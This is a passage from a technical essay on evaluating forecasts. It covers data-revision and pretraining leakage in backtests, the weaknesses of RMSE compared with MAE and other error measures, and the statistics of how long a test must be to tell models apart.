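With final figures, the transmission model looks almost as accurate as the statistical methods. With the figures of the time, it was clearly worse.

McDonald and colleagues also ran their COVID-19 models on both kinds of data. Final data made the average scores look up to 10% better and changed the ranking. Two of their data sources used medical insurance claims to measure the share of doctor's visits for COVID-like symptoms. With final data, the two were about equally useful for forecasting cases. With the vintages, one still improved the forecasts substantially, but the other, which was revised more heavily, added almost nothing to a model based on past cases alone.

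The mistake also occurs in prominent work. In 2026, Aygün and others reported in *Nature* that an AI system that writes forecasting software had beaten the main US ensemble forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11%. The comparison covered the 2024–25 season and used the weighted interval score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts given as ranges (lower is better). The ensemble had made its forecasts from the figures available at the time, whereas the AI system's models had the final figures.

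*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) groups the same forecasts by how much the last figure before each forecast origin was later revised. When the revision was 1% or less, the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate. When it was more than 25%, the AI system's score was 31% lower than the other set's. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference.

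This evidence is less direct than a test of one model on both kinds of data, because the AI system and the ensemble could also differ in how well they handle unstable periods. Still, we would expect this kind of leakage to produce an advantage that disappears when the data did not change. The lost advantage does not show that the method was poor, since a revised version of the system forecast the following season in real time and led the rankings for all three diseases it covered.

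The remedy is to save old versions of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that records when the events behind each figure happened and when the database issued the figure, so users can retrieve the data as they stood on any past day. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps a similar archive for the US economy. The firm could save a copy of its sales table every evening, make each forecast from that evening's copy, and score it against the final figures, which show how much customers actually bought.

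In the vintage from any given evening, the older figures have had weeks of corrections and the newest have had none. A model fitted to that vintage learns mainly from corrected figures but has to forecast from uncorrected ones. *Forecasting* notes that this is the conventional approach and that forecasts can in principle improve if the model accounts for revisions, for example by training on figures as they stood at each past date.

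If no old versions of the data exist, the firm can leave the most recent days out of the model's inputs. If most corrections arrive within three days, for instance, a model that ignores the latest three days gains little from the corrections. Forecasting without those days is harder, so the RMSE may overstate the error of a model that will use the incomplete figures. The firm can also start saving copies of the data now and run the backtest once it has enough.

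### Models that have trained on the answer

A pretrained forecasting model adds a second date to check, the end of its training data. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast for January 2010 whose inputs end in December 2009, but whose model was trained on data up to 2015, years past the forecast origin.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* traces the datasets behind 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. One dataset of Australian electricity demand was training data for two models and supposedly unseen test data for two others. Overlaps are hard to find because the same series appears renamed, rescaled or shortened in different collections. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that people find copied numbers harder to recognise than copied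 text.

Leakage is *direct* if the test series itself was in the training data, and *indirect* if the training data contained other series that moved with it over the same dates. *Rethinking Evaluation* describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz that shows how large the indirect effect can be. They trained a model on bus, road and train traffic in Madrid and had it forecast metro traffic, which was not in the training data. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it.

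Nearly all the training series in Madrid resembled the metro series, so this was close to a worst case. *Rethinking Evaluation* reports a test in which only seven of the 484 training series were stock indices, like the target, the American S&P 500. When those seven series covered the 2020 market crash, the average error in forecasting the S&P 500 up to the start of May was 190 points, compared with 217 when they ended in 2019. The two models were equally accurate over the rest of the year, which suggests that the model trained on the longer series had learned about the crash rather than about stock prices in general.

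Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect for direct leakage. They studied daily rainfall from American gauges and Chronos, a family of pretrained models whose training files are public. They matched 299 test windows from 2010–2014 with the training files value by value, and compared Chronos's forecasts for them with its forecasts for 300 windows from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Chronos forecast the first group slightly worse, though it should have forecast that group better if training on a gauge's record had helped.

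The gauges in the training files were harder to forecast, including for five models from other families whose published training data did not contain them. After adjusting for this, Yang and colleagues estimate that any advantage from direct leakage was below about 5% to 6%. The percentage refers to cross-entropy, which measures how little probability the model gave to the values that occurred, so it does not translate into a percentage of RMSE. The usual error measures were no use here because about 73% of the days were dry and the models' central forecast was mostly zero, so the errors depended on how much it had rained and hardly at all on the model.

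The bound is also less tight than it looks. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more, and the bound is lower than that only because the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

A second experiment helps explain the result. Yang and colleagues added copies of rainfall windows to training data and counted how many times a model had to process a window before it forecast that window noticeably better than unfamiliar ones. Most models needed between 8 and 80 repetitions, and one showed no effect after 320. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos, in its original training, processed each day of the rainfall records about once and almost never processed a complete test window.

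The small bound and the large effects in Madrid can both be right, because they concern different kinds of leakage. The neighbouring gauges recorded many of the same storms as the gauges in the training files. Any benefit from training on those storms would help both groups of windows and cancel out of the comparison, whereas in Madrid that kind of benefit was the whole effect. The count of 401 datasets shows how often leakage could occur but does not measure its size.

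The bound also does not extend to other models. In the experiment with planted copies, models from the TimesFM family also responded to near-copies and to blends of a test window with other series. Yang and colleagues also cite a comparison of two versions of Moirai, another pretrained model. The version whose training data overlapped with the test data scored better on most of the affected datasets, but the two versions' training data also differed in other ways.

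If the firm has never published its sales, a pretrained model is unlikely to have trained on them directly. It may still have trained on public series from the same weeks, such as web searches or road traffic, that correlated with the firm's demand.

### When later training data make forecasts worse

Training on later data does not always lower the error. Chen and colleagues compared financial forecasting models trained only up to the forecast date with versions trained on one to three further years, giving each the same inputs. When models trained on US data forecast the US stock market, the later versions had higher squared errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon, probably because relationships learned from later years fitted earlier markets less well. With training data from around the world, the later data typically helped slightly. A forecaster who discovers this kind of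 leakage therefore can't correct the RMSE by adding a standard percentage.

Language models raise the same problem when they forecast a past week, because news reports in their training data may describe what happened. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares language models whose training text ended before the forecast date with versions trained on later text. The measure is the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's return relative to its volatility. Later text raised the ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third model showed no such pattern.

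Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to suppress language models' memories of five large companies' shares during forecasting. For the most affected of five models, the average correction to the backtested return was −67.1%. That figure depends on how well the method separates memory from legitimate reasoning. The method brought the ranking of eleven models somewhat closer to their ranking on later data, raising the correlation from 0.78 to 0.85.

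Removing company names from the question is a simpler precaution, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that models can still recognise events from subtler clues. Testing only on dates after the end of the training data removes the bias, but the test period is then short and can detect only large differences.

### Testing on data recorded after release

The simplest protection is to start the held-out window after every model in the comparison has been released. No model can then have trained on those days, directly or through related series. But a forecaster can't measure leakage by comparing a model's error before and after its release, because the data may have become easier or harder to forecast.

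Yang and colleagues had this problem. Rainfall recorded after the release of Chronos was easier to forecast than older rainfall, and the difference was about twice as large as the effect they were trying to measure. A simple comparison would have made it look as if training on the test data had hurt the model. Dividing the model's error by a benchmark's error in each period would partly correct for the change in difficulty, but only to the extent that the change affects both equally.

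*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained models, on data from 2026, after those models were released. The pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. On hourly electricity data, a simple statistical method, Theta, ranked first, although the best pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from the seasonal naive forecast.

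The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best pretrained model's scaled error was 28% below that of the best classical method. That model is from the TimesFM family, and its developers say Wikipedia page visits made up most of the family's original training data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi regard such familiarity as a weaker form of contamination that a later test date cannot remove. The test RMSE is still a fair guide for a firm that wants to forecast Wikipedia traffic, because the model will have the same advantage next week, but a firm that sells drinks should not expect a similar gain.

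Even when the test data come from after the model's release, the forecaster may already know the outcome when producing the forecasts. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, therefore distinguishes its test on recent data from a live evaluation. In the live evaluation, a scheduled program issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after its forecast origin, while most of the outcomes are still unknown.

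Several public benchmarks now work this way. *TS-Arena* (2025) accepts only forecasts that arrive before the outcomes exist, and has run for a year on energy data. Impermanent, a benchmark by Garza and others, applies the same rule to activity on the software site GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) is a continuously refreshed benchmark for pretrained forecasting models.

A live test blocks all of these routes because the test days have not happened yet. Nobody can smooth the series with their values, look up their observed weather, use corrections that have not arrived or train a model on them. Its main drawback is that it is slow. Collecting a year of daily errors takes a year, and by then the firm may want to test a newer model.

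## What RMSE rewards and when it misranks models

A backtest without leakage can still rank the wrong model first if the score measures something other than what the user needs. In the firm's test, model B had the lower RMSE, but model A had the lower MAE and was closer to actual demand on five of the seven days.

### One bad Saturday

RMSE squares the errors, so a miss of 10 units counts 25 times as much as a miss of 2. Model A missed by 10 on Saturday, and that day accounts for 38% of A's total absolute error but two thirds of its total squared error. Without Saturday, A's RMSE falls from 4.63 to 2.89 while model B's stays at 4.00, so A ranks ahead of B instead of behind it.

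Model B would have the lower RMSE if A's Saturday error exceeded 7.9 units, but the lower MAE only if that error exceeded 12. The actual error was between these thresholds, so B had the lower RMSE and A had the lower MAE.

*Mean absolute error and root mean square error* gives an identity that connects the two measures:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|e|),$$

where the last term is the variance of the sizes of the errors. For model A this is 21.43 = 13.80 + 7.63. Model B's errors are all the same size, so the variance is zero and its RMSE equals its MAE. RMSE therefore goes up when errors are uneven, as well as when they are large on average. At the other extreme, if the whole error falls on one day, RMSE is $\sqrt{n}$ times MAE, or 2.65 times over a week.

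Whether large errors should get extra weight depends on what they cost the firm. If it can hire extra drivers at a fixed price per unit delivered, being 10 units short on one day costs the same as being 2 units short on each of five days. If it has only a small reserve of drivers and loses customers once that runs out, the single large miss is worse, and B's steadiness is valuable.

The firm should not drop Saturday just because it decides the result. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, accept that throwing out errors several orders of magnitude larger than the rest might be justifiable. A's Saturday error is only twice its next largest, and Saturday is the busiest day of the week.

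### Means and medians

RMSE and MAE also favour different forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $\mu$ its mean and $x$ the forecast. The expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - x)^2 .$$

Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between the forecast and the mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best forecast is the mean. For absolute error, raising the forecast slightly reduces the error if the outcome is above it and increases the error if the outcome is below. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above, which makes the median the best forecast.

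Suppose demand for one product is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The mean is 4 and the median is 0.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the mean) | 4.90 | 4.8 |
| 0 (the median) | 6.32 | 4.0 |

Both forecasts are based on the same knowledge of demand, but one has the lower RMSE and the other the lower MAE. The forecast with the lower MAE is always zero, so if the firm chose it and stocked that amount, it would never have the product in stock. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against using measures that favour the median for series like this one, where many values are zero.

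Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how an error measure that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can mislead. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. The "statistician" knew the process behind the data and forecast the true mean for each day, while the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician had a much lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61).

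Nobody had told the statistician which error measure would be used. A forecaster with the same knowledge who expected to be judged on absolute error would have forecast the median, which was 0.455 times the mean, and would have had an average absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a forecast should either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

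A model trained to minimise squared errors learns to predict the mean, so it has an advantage under RMSE over a model trained for another target. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that compare models by MAE after training the proposed model on absolute errors and all its competitors on squared errors.

A forecaster can also change the target by accident, for example by modelling the logarithm of demand. If that logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, a model trained on squared errors forecasts the logarithm's mean, and converting this back into units gives the *median* of demand. The mean of demand is $e^{s^2/2}$ times the median. With $s = 0.5$, the converted forecast is 12% below the mean and has an RMSE 2.4% higher than the mean would have, which could easily decide a close comparison.

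Kolassa (2020), in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, argues that comparing methods on several measures requires a separate forecast for each measure. Hewamalage and colleagues cite evidence that this matters less in practice. Koutsandreas and others found that, in large samples, the same methods came out best on many different measures, and that training on one measure and testing on another barely affected accuracy.

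These results are compatible with Gneiting's simulation, because his asset values were extremely skewed. When outcomes are roughly symmetric, the mean and the median are close, so it matters little which one the model forecasts. The forecaster can get some idea of which case applies by checking whether the model's errors on earlier data are skewed.

### Why smooth forecasts do well

Uncertainty about timing has a similar effect. Suppose one customer orders 70 units every week, on an unpredictable day. The table shows the RMSE over a week for three ways of forecasting these orders.

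| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 70 units on the wrong day | 9,800 | 37.4 |
| No order | 4,900 | 26.5 |
| 10 units every day | 4,200 | 24.5 |

If one order of 70 units arrives on a random day each week, a forecast of the right size on the wrong day produces two errors, one on the forecast day and one on the day the order arrives. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. A forecaster who picks a day at random will be right one week in seven, but the RMSE over many weeks is still 34.6. Forecasting 10 units every day gives the lowest RMSE, although no day has an order of that size.

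Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a general formula. Suppose that the outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast varies around zero with a standard deviation of $s$, and their correlation is $\rho$. The expected squared error is

$$1 + s^2 - 2\rho s ,$$

which is lowest when $s = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the outcome has an RMSE of 1.00, no better than forecasting zero every time. Halving its swings lowers the RMSE to 0.87, although the forecast contains no new information about the future.

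Subich and colleagues measured this smoothing in GraphCast, DeepMind's neural network for global weather forecasting, which was trained to minimize squared errors. In its five-day forecasts, weather patterns at scales below about 1,250 km had lost at least a quarter of their energy. The researchers then trained it further with a modified loss that separates errors in the strength of weather patterns from errors in their position. This improved the effective resolution from about 1,250 km to about 160 km, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the second marks the scale below which the new forecasts had too much energy rather than too little.

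In forecasts of tropical cyclones from June to September 2022, the original model made storms too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model largely avoided this and predicted the storms' positions just as accurately. The two models had nearly the same RMSE, but Subich and colleagues calculated it for averages of nine forecasts with different starting times. Averaging smooths both models' forecasts, so this comparison could easily miss a higher RMSE in the retrained model's sharper individual forecasts.

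*FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the same loss in another weather model. On its own, the loss could slightly worsen RMSE because it no longer rewarded the model for blurring its forecasts. Combined with two other changes to the training, it gave much more realistic detail with very similar squared errors. Comparing RMSE alone would have given little reason to choose the more realistic model.

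RMSE penalizes the same position error more heavily for small features than for large ones. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula by which misplacing a weather pattern by 50 km adds over a thousand times as much squared error when its wavelength is 200 km as when it is 8,000 km, for patterns of equal strength. A model trained on squared errors therefore learns to weaken small storms long before it weakens large weather systems.

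To check whether smoothness alone explains one model's lower RMSE, a forecaster can smooth the other model's forecasts by the amount that minimizes RMSE on earlier data, then compare the two again. GraphCast's developers ran a similar check and found that smoothing did not explain all of their model's advantage.

A smooth forecast may be what the user needs. A forecast of ten units a day is good for setting a firm's monthly budget but poor for deciding whether to keep a van free for a 70-unit order.

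### Combining errors

When a single RMSE covers several series, the ranking of models can also depend on the units used for each series. Suppose the firm sells about 1,000 units a day of one product and 10 of another. Model C misses by 50 units on the first and 1 on the second, while model D misses by 49 and 5. D has the lower pooled RMSE, 34.8 against 35.4, although its error on the small product is half of that product's sales. If the firm counted the large product in crates of 100, C would have the lower RMSE, 0.79 against 3.55. Hewamalage and colleagues accept that a business may care more about its larger series, but the business should then choose the weights itself rather than let them depend on the units in its database.

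Combining errors from different horizons in one RMSE also gives some errors more weight than others. In a seven-day forecast of a random walk, for example, the last three days contribute 64% of the expected squared error and the first day only 4%. A firm that acts only on tomorrow's forecast would choose a model mostly by errors that don't affect it. Computing a separate RMSE for each horizon avoids this problem.

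Comparing models by RMSE also requires scoring them on the same dates. If a missing input had stopped model A from forecasting Saturday, its RMSE over the other six days would have been 2.89, much lower than if it had made the forecast. Comparing both models on those six days would be fairer, but it would still leave out A's worst day. In practice the firm would need some forecast for Saturday, so the test should include the firm's fallback forecast. With the seasonal naive forecast, which missed by 11 units, A's RMSE over all seven days would be 4.94.

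The order of averaging can also change which model ranks first. Suppose one model has RMSEs of 3 and 4 in two successive weeks and another has 1 and 5.5, with the same number of forecasts each week. The second model ranks first if we average the weekly RMSEs (3.25 against 3.5), but the first model ranks first if we average the squared errors across both weeks before taking the square root (3.54 against 3.95).

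| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Average of the two | All days pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 4 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Second model | 1 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 3.95 |

The second model has the lower average weekly RMSE, but the first has the lower RMSE if the forecaster pools all 14 squared errors before taking the root. Pooling gives the bad week more weight, for the same reason that squaring gives a bad day more weight. Either method is defensible, but the forecaster should choose one before seeing the results.

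Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, point out that the ranking can depend on how the same forecasts are expressed, for example as levels or as changes. Suppose that on Sunday one model forecasts Monday and Tuesday, and both forecasts are 3 units too low. A second model's forecast is 2 too low for Monday and 2 too high for Tuesday. The second model has the lower RMSE, 2 against 3, and gets the two-day total exactly right. But the first model gets the *change* from Monday to Tuesday exactly right, while the second misses it by 4.

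Clements and Hendry proposed a measure whose rankings stay the same under such transformations. *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, a reply, objects that this is only one of several criteria, and that the supporting simulations had no obvious relationship to real data. A firm usually knows which quantity it will use, so it can avoid the problem by scoring forecasts of that quantity. This would be the total if it orders stock for both days, or the change if it is deciding how many drivers to add on Tuesday.

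### Relative and scaled errors

Relative RMSE has no units, so it can be averaged across products. The average should be a geometric mean. Suppose a model's relative RMSE is 0.5 on one product and 2 on another. The ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the model look 25% worse than the benchmark. Dividing the benchmark's RMSE by the model's instead also gives an average of 1.25, which makes the *benchmark* look 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 whichever RMSE is the denominator.

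Over a single week, relative RMSE also depends on how well the benchmark happened to perform. If the held-out week had closely resembled the week before, the seasonal naive forecast might have had an RMSE of 2. Model A's relative RMSE would then have been 2.3 instead of 0.79, with no change in its own errors. A ratio that high could dominate an average over many products.

A *scaled error* avoids this by taking its benchmark from the training data, which usually cover a longer period. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the best-known version, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They considered it the best available measure of forecast accuracy. MASE divides a model's MAE by a naive forecast's MAE on the training data. The RMSSE does the same with squared errors.

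A model's MASE depends on which naive forecast is used to scale its errors. In the week before the test, repeating the previous day's demand would have missed by 14.2 units on average. Dividing by that gives model A a MASE of 0.26 and model B 0.28, which makes both look very accurate. Most of the difference comes from the weekly pattern, which the seasonal naive forecast captures, so that forecast gives a fairer scale for this series. Hewamalage and colleagues add that scaled errors can mislead when the level of a series shifts, because the training data no longer indicate how large the errors should be.

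Other unitless measures have worse faults. R², the share of variation a model explains, can be close to 1 for forecasts that merely track a random walk. Percentage errors were the most common measure in three of the four business surveys Gneiting lists, but they are undefined when demand is zero and can strongly favour low forecasts. In his simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's.

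### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces the choice between squared and absolute errors back to 1757. The current argument in the earth sciences began with Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*. They call RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on the variability of the errors and the square root of their number, as well as on their average size.

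Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) argued in Eos that comparing models by their RMSEs "lacks merit". They cite Armstrong, who advised forecasters not to use RMSE at all. They also note that RMSE can rise while the average size of the errors falls, so a reader can't tell from RMSE alone whether the average error grew or shrank.

They are right that RMSE does not measure the average size of the errors, but this is a fault only if the user wants to know the average size. Their point about the number of errors is weaker. The highest possible RMSE for a given MAE grows with the square root of the number of errors, but RMSE itself need not grow. When Chai and Draxler simulated normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, RMSE settled at 1.00 and MAE at 0.80 as the number of errors increased. Still, if large errors are rare, a short test will often miss them, and the RMSE will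 then tend to rise as the test gets longer.

Chai and Draxler defend RMSE but don't claim that it is superior. If errors are normal and average zero, RMSE estimates their standard deviation, which describes the whole distribution, so about two thirds of errors will be smaller than the RMSE. They also argue that the extra weight on large errors usually makes differences between models easier to see. But they recommend using several measures, and with only 4 or 10 errors they would rather print the errors themselves. That is good advice for a seven-day test, where the full list fits in one small table.

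Willmott and others had argued that measures based on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, and so can't serve as distances. Chai and Draxler show that the critics' counterexample applies to the mean squared error, and that its square root, the RMSE, obeys the rule.

Hodson argues that neither RMSE nor MAE is inherently better and that the choice should depend on how the errors are distributed. For independent normal errors, the probability density of an error $e$ is proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$. Multiplying the densities for all days adds up the squared errors in the exponent, so the model with the lowest RMSE makes the observed data most probable. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails, and its density is proportional to $\exp(-|e|/b)$. If the errors follow this distribution, the model with the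 lowest MAE makes the data most probable, for the same reason.

Hodson considers it unnecessary and potentially confusing to report both measures when the evidence clearly supports one error distribution. A week of errors is unlikely to provide such evidence. For example, Model A's seven errors are only about 1.5 times as probable under the best-fitting normal distribution as under the best-fitting Laplace distribution.

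Hodson asks which model most probably describes the data, while Gneiting asks which forecast is best for a given loss. The firm's choice is closer to Gneiting's problem, because a shortage costs the firm the same whatever distribution the errors follow. Hodson's argument is more relevant to a scientist studying how rivers respond to rain.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to relying on either measure. They argue that machine-learning research treats tiny reductions in average error on a few standard datasets as progress, and that tests should also measure whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns and whether they help with decisions. For example, a model designed to ignore isolated outliers may represent a series better despite having larger errors. However, a model that failed to predict those outliers would look the same. Effects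 on decisions are easier to test, provided that the user can quantify the harm the errors cause.

### Using the cost of errors

Suppose the firm stocks exactly what a model forecasts. Each unit of unmet demand costs it $s$ and each unsold unit costs it $u$. During the held-out week, model A would have left the firm short by 17 units in total and with 9 units too many. Model B would have left it short by 16 and with 12 too many. The costs are

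$$\text{A: } 17s + 9u, \qquad \text{B: } 16s + 12u ,$$

so A is cheaper if a missing unit costs less than three times as much as an unsold one, and B is cheaper if it costs more. Neither RMSE nor MAE could have shown this, because both ignore the direction of the errors.

If a missing unit costs $s$ and an unsold one costs a different amount, $u$, the cheapest amount to stock is the level that demand stays below with probability $s/(s+u)$, rather than the mean or the median. If a missing unit costs 3 and an unsold one costs 1, that probability is 75%, so the firm should usually stock more than it expects to sell.

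At those costs, A and B would each cost the firm 60 for the week if it used their forecasts unchanged. Adding 3 units to each of A's forecasts would have reduced its cost to 41, and adding 4 to each of B's would have reduced its cost to 24. B benefits more because its shortages were all the same size, so a single margin removes them all. These margins are the best in hindsight, and the firm would have to choose its margins using earlier data.

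## How long the test has to be

Model B's RMSE of 4.00 comes from only seven errors, and another seven days would have given a different figure even if neither demand nor the model had changed. The test week may also differ from the weeks in which the firm will use the model, for example because it contains a holiday. A longer test helps with the first problem by including more errors in the calculation, but it helps with the second only if it covers different conditions.

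### How much chance affects a week's RMSE

Suppose a model's daily errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Over a very long test its RMSE would settle at $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is the true RMSE that a short test estimates. Each error divided by $\sigma$ is a standard normal variable, and the sum of $n$ such variables squared has a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. The squared errors add up to $n \cdot \text{RMSE}^2$, so

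$$\frac{n \cdot \text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_n .$$

With seven degrees of freedom, a chi-square variable lies between 1.69 and 16.01 in 95% of cases. Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a range of 0.49 to 1.51 for RMSE/$\sigma$. A model with a true RMSE of 5 could therefore score 2.5 in one week and 7.5 in another.

| Days | 95% range of RMSE/$\sigma$ | Ratio of two independent RMSEs needed for significance at 5% |
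|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.49 to 1.51 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 1.5 |
| 91 | 0.85 to 1.14 | 1.2 |
| 365 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 1.1 |

We can use the same range to estimate the true RMSE from an observed one. Dividing model B's observed RMSE of 4.00 by 1.51 and by 0.49 gives 2.6 and 8.1, so its true RMSE could be anywhere between those values. For model A the range is 3.1 to 9.4. These figures are only a rough guide, because B's seven errors were all the same size and hardly look normally distributed.

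With normal errors, the standard deviation of RMSE/$\sigma$ over $n$ days is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many days. Fat-tailed errors require a longer test because they increase the uncertainty, by a factor of about 1.6 if they follow the Laplace distribution.

A forecaster can do this calculation before the test to decide how much data to hold out. *Benchmarking memory and nonlinear processing capacity of quantum recurrent neural networks* (2026) does so for errors that are differences between two random values from −1 to 1. With 150 points, the RMSE should fall within 0.079 (about 10%) of 0.816 about 95% of the time.

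### Why shared days help

The last column of the table concerns the ratio of two RMSEs. A difference is *significant at 5%* if two equally accurate models would produce one that large or larger at most 5% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, the ratio of their mean squared errors follows an F distribution. With seven days of errors for each model, that ratio has to reach 4.99 to be significant, so one RMSE must be about 2.2 times the other. Model A's RMSE is 1.16 times model B's, so the difference is not significant by this test.

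Two models that forecast the same days rarely have independent errors. If a storm keeps customers at home on Tuesday, both forecasts will be too high and both RMSEs will rise. The storm makes each RMSE a less reliable estimate but gives little evidence about which model is better. A paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two models' squared errors on each day, removes much of this shared error.

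For normal errors with equal variance and a correlation of $r$ between the models, pairing multiplies the variance of the average difference by $1-r^2$. With $r = 0.9$ this factor is 0.19, which has the same effect as testing on about five times as many days. In *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, Jolliffe and Ebert therefore recommend a confidence interval for the difference between two scores, which is more powerful than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. *Detecting improvements in forecast correlation skill* similarly points out that a widely used test is unsuitable for forecasts scored by their correlation with the outcome, because it assumes that the competing systems are independent.

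The firm's week is an exception, because pairing would not make the comparison of models A and B more precise. B's squared error was 16 on all seven days, so it could not rise and fall with A's, even though the two models missed in the same direction every day and their errors had a correlation of 0.80. Real errors would almost never be so regular.

### How many forecasts an improvement needs

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how long a test has to be for a given reduction in mean squared error to be significant at 5%. For each case, he simulated a million pairs of error series from equally accurate models and recorded the ratio of error variances that was exceeded in only 5% of the pairs. The errors had a mean of zero, so this is essentially a ratio of mean squared errors. He varied the correlation between the two models' errors and the correlation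 of each model's errors from one period to the next.

The table converts some of his ratios for normal errors into the reduction in mean squared error that a test would have to show. His test is one-sided, meaning the forecaster has decided in advance which model should be better. A two-sided test would require larger reductions.

| Correlation between models | Correlation between periods | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
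|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64% | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 41% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 46% | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 57% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

The corresponding reductions in RMSE are smaller. A mean squared error 20% lower means an RMSE about 11% lower.

Ashley concludes that a test with far fewer than 40 forecasts is unlikely to be adequate, and that detecting a 20% reduction typically takes more than 100. The second figure is somewhat too high for models whose errors are closely correlated, because he treats a ratio of 1.45 as a 45% reduction when it is strictly 31%. With this corrected, and assuming that errors are uncorrelated from one period to the next, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 40 forecasts if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, 160 if it is 0.5, and over 200 if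 they are independent.

He also tried errors with fatter tails, from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. For independent models and 10 forecasts, the required ratio rose from 3.18 to 4.50. With a correlation of 0.9 between the models, the ratio hardly changed, so the correlation structure mattered more than the shape of the distribution.

His example from real data agrees with the simulations. Over 96 quarterly forecasts of US share price growth, a statistical model had a mean squared error 16% lower than a forecast of no change, and the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.83. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of the average difference in loss, gave a p-value of 0.06, so even 24 years of forecasts were barely enough to detect the difference.

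In *A New Technique for Postsample Model Selection and Validation* (1997), Ashley reconsiders a result from a study he co-authored in 1980. In that study, using past consumer spending to help forecast advertising spending cut the mean squared error by 26% over 20 quarters, which was reported as significant at the 9% level. His new method, which repeatedly resamples the errors, put the significance level between 18% and 27%, and he withdrew the claim that consumer spending helped. The reduction would have had to exceed 40% to be significant at the 5% level.

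Model B's mean squared error is 25% below model A's, almost the same reduction from about a third as many forecasts. The firm can estimate how long it would take to confirm an advantage of this size. For normal errors that are independent from day to day, the logarithm of the ratio of two mean squared errors has a standard deviation of about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{n}} .$$

If the true reduction is 25% and the models' errors are independent, a two-sided test needs about 180 days for that reduction to just reach significance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.80, it needs about 65. With tests of these lengths, chance would push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% probability of detecting the advantage, a firm needs roughly 370 days if the errors are independent, or 130 if their correlation is 0.80.

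Few forecasters can spare so much data. Ashley admits that holding back much more than 30 to 40 periods is often impractical in economics, and suggests accepting a significance level of 10% or even 20%. A looser threshold is reasonable for a firm choosing between two models that cost the same to run, since it has to use one of them anyway, but less reasonable if the apparent winner is expensive to install.

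### When errors are not independent

The day counts above assume that daily errors are independent. But if a model misses a change in customers' habits, its forecasts may be too low for several days in a row, and those errors partly repeat the same information.

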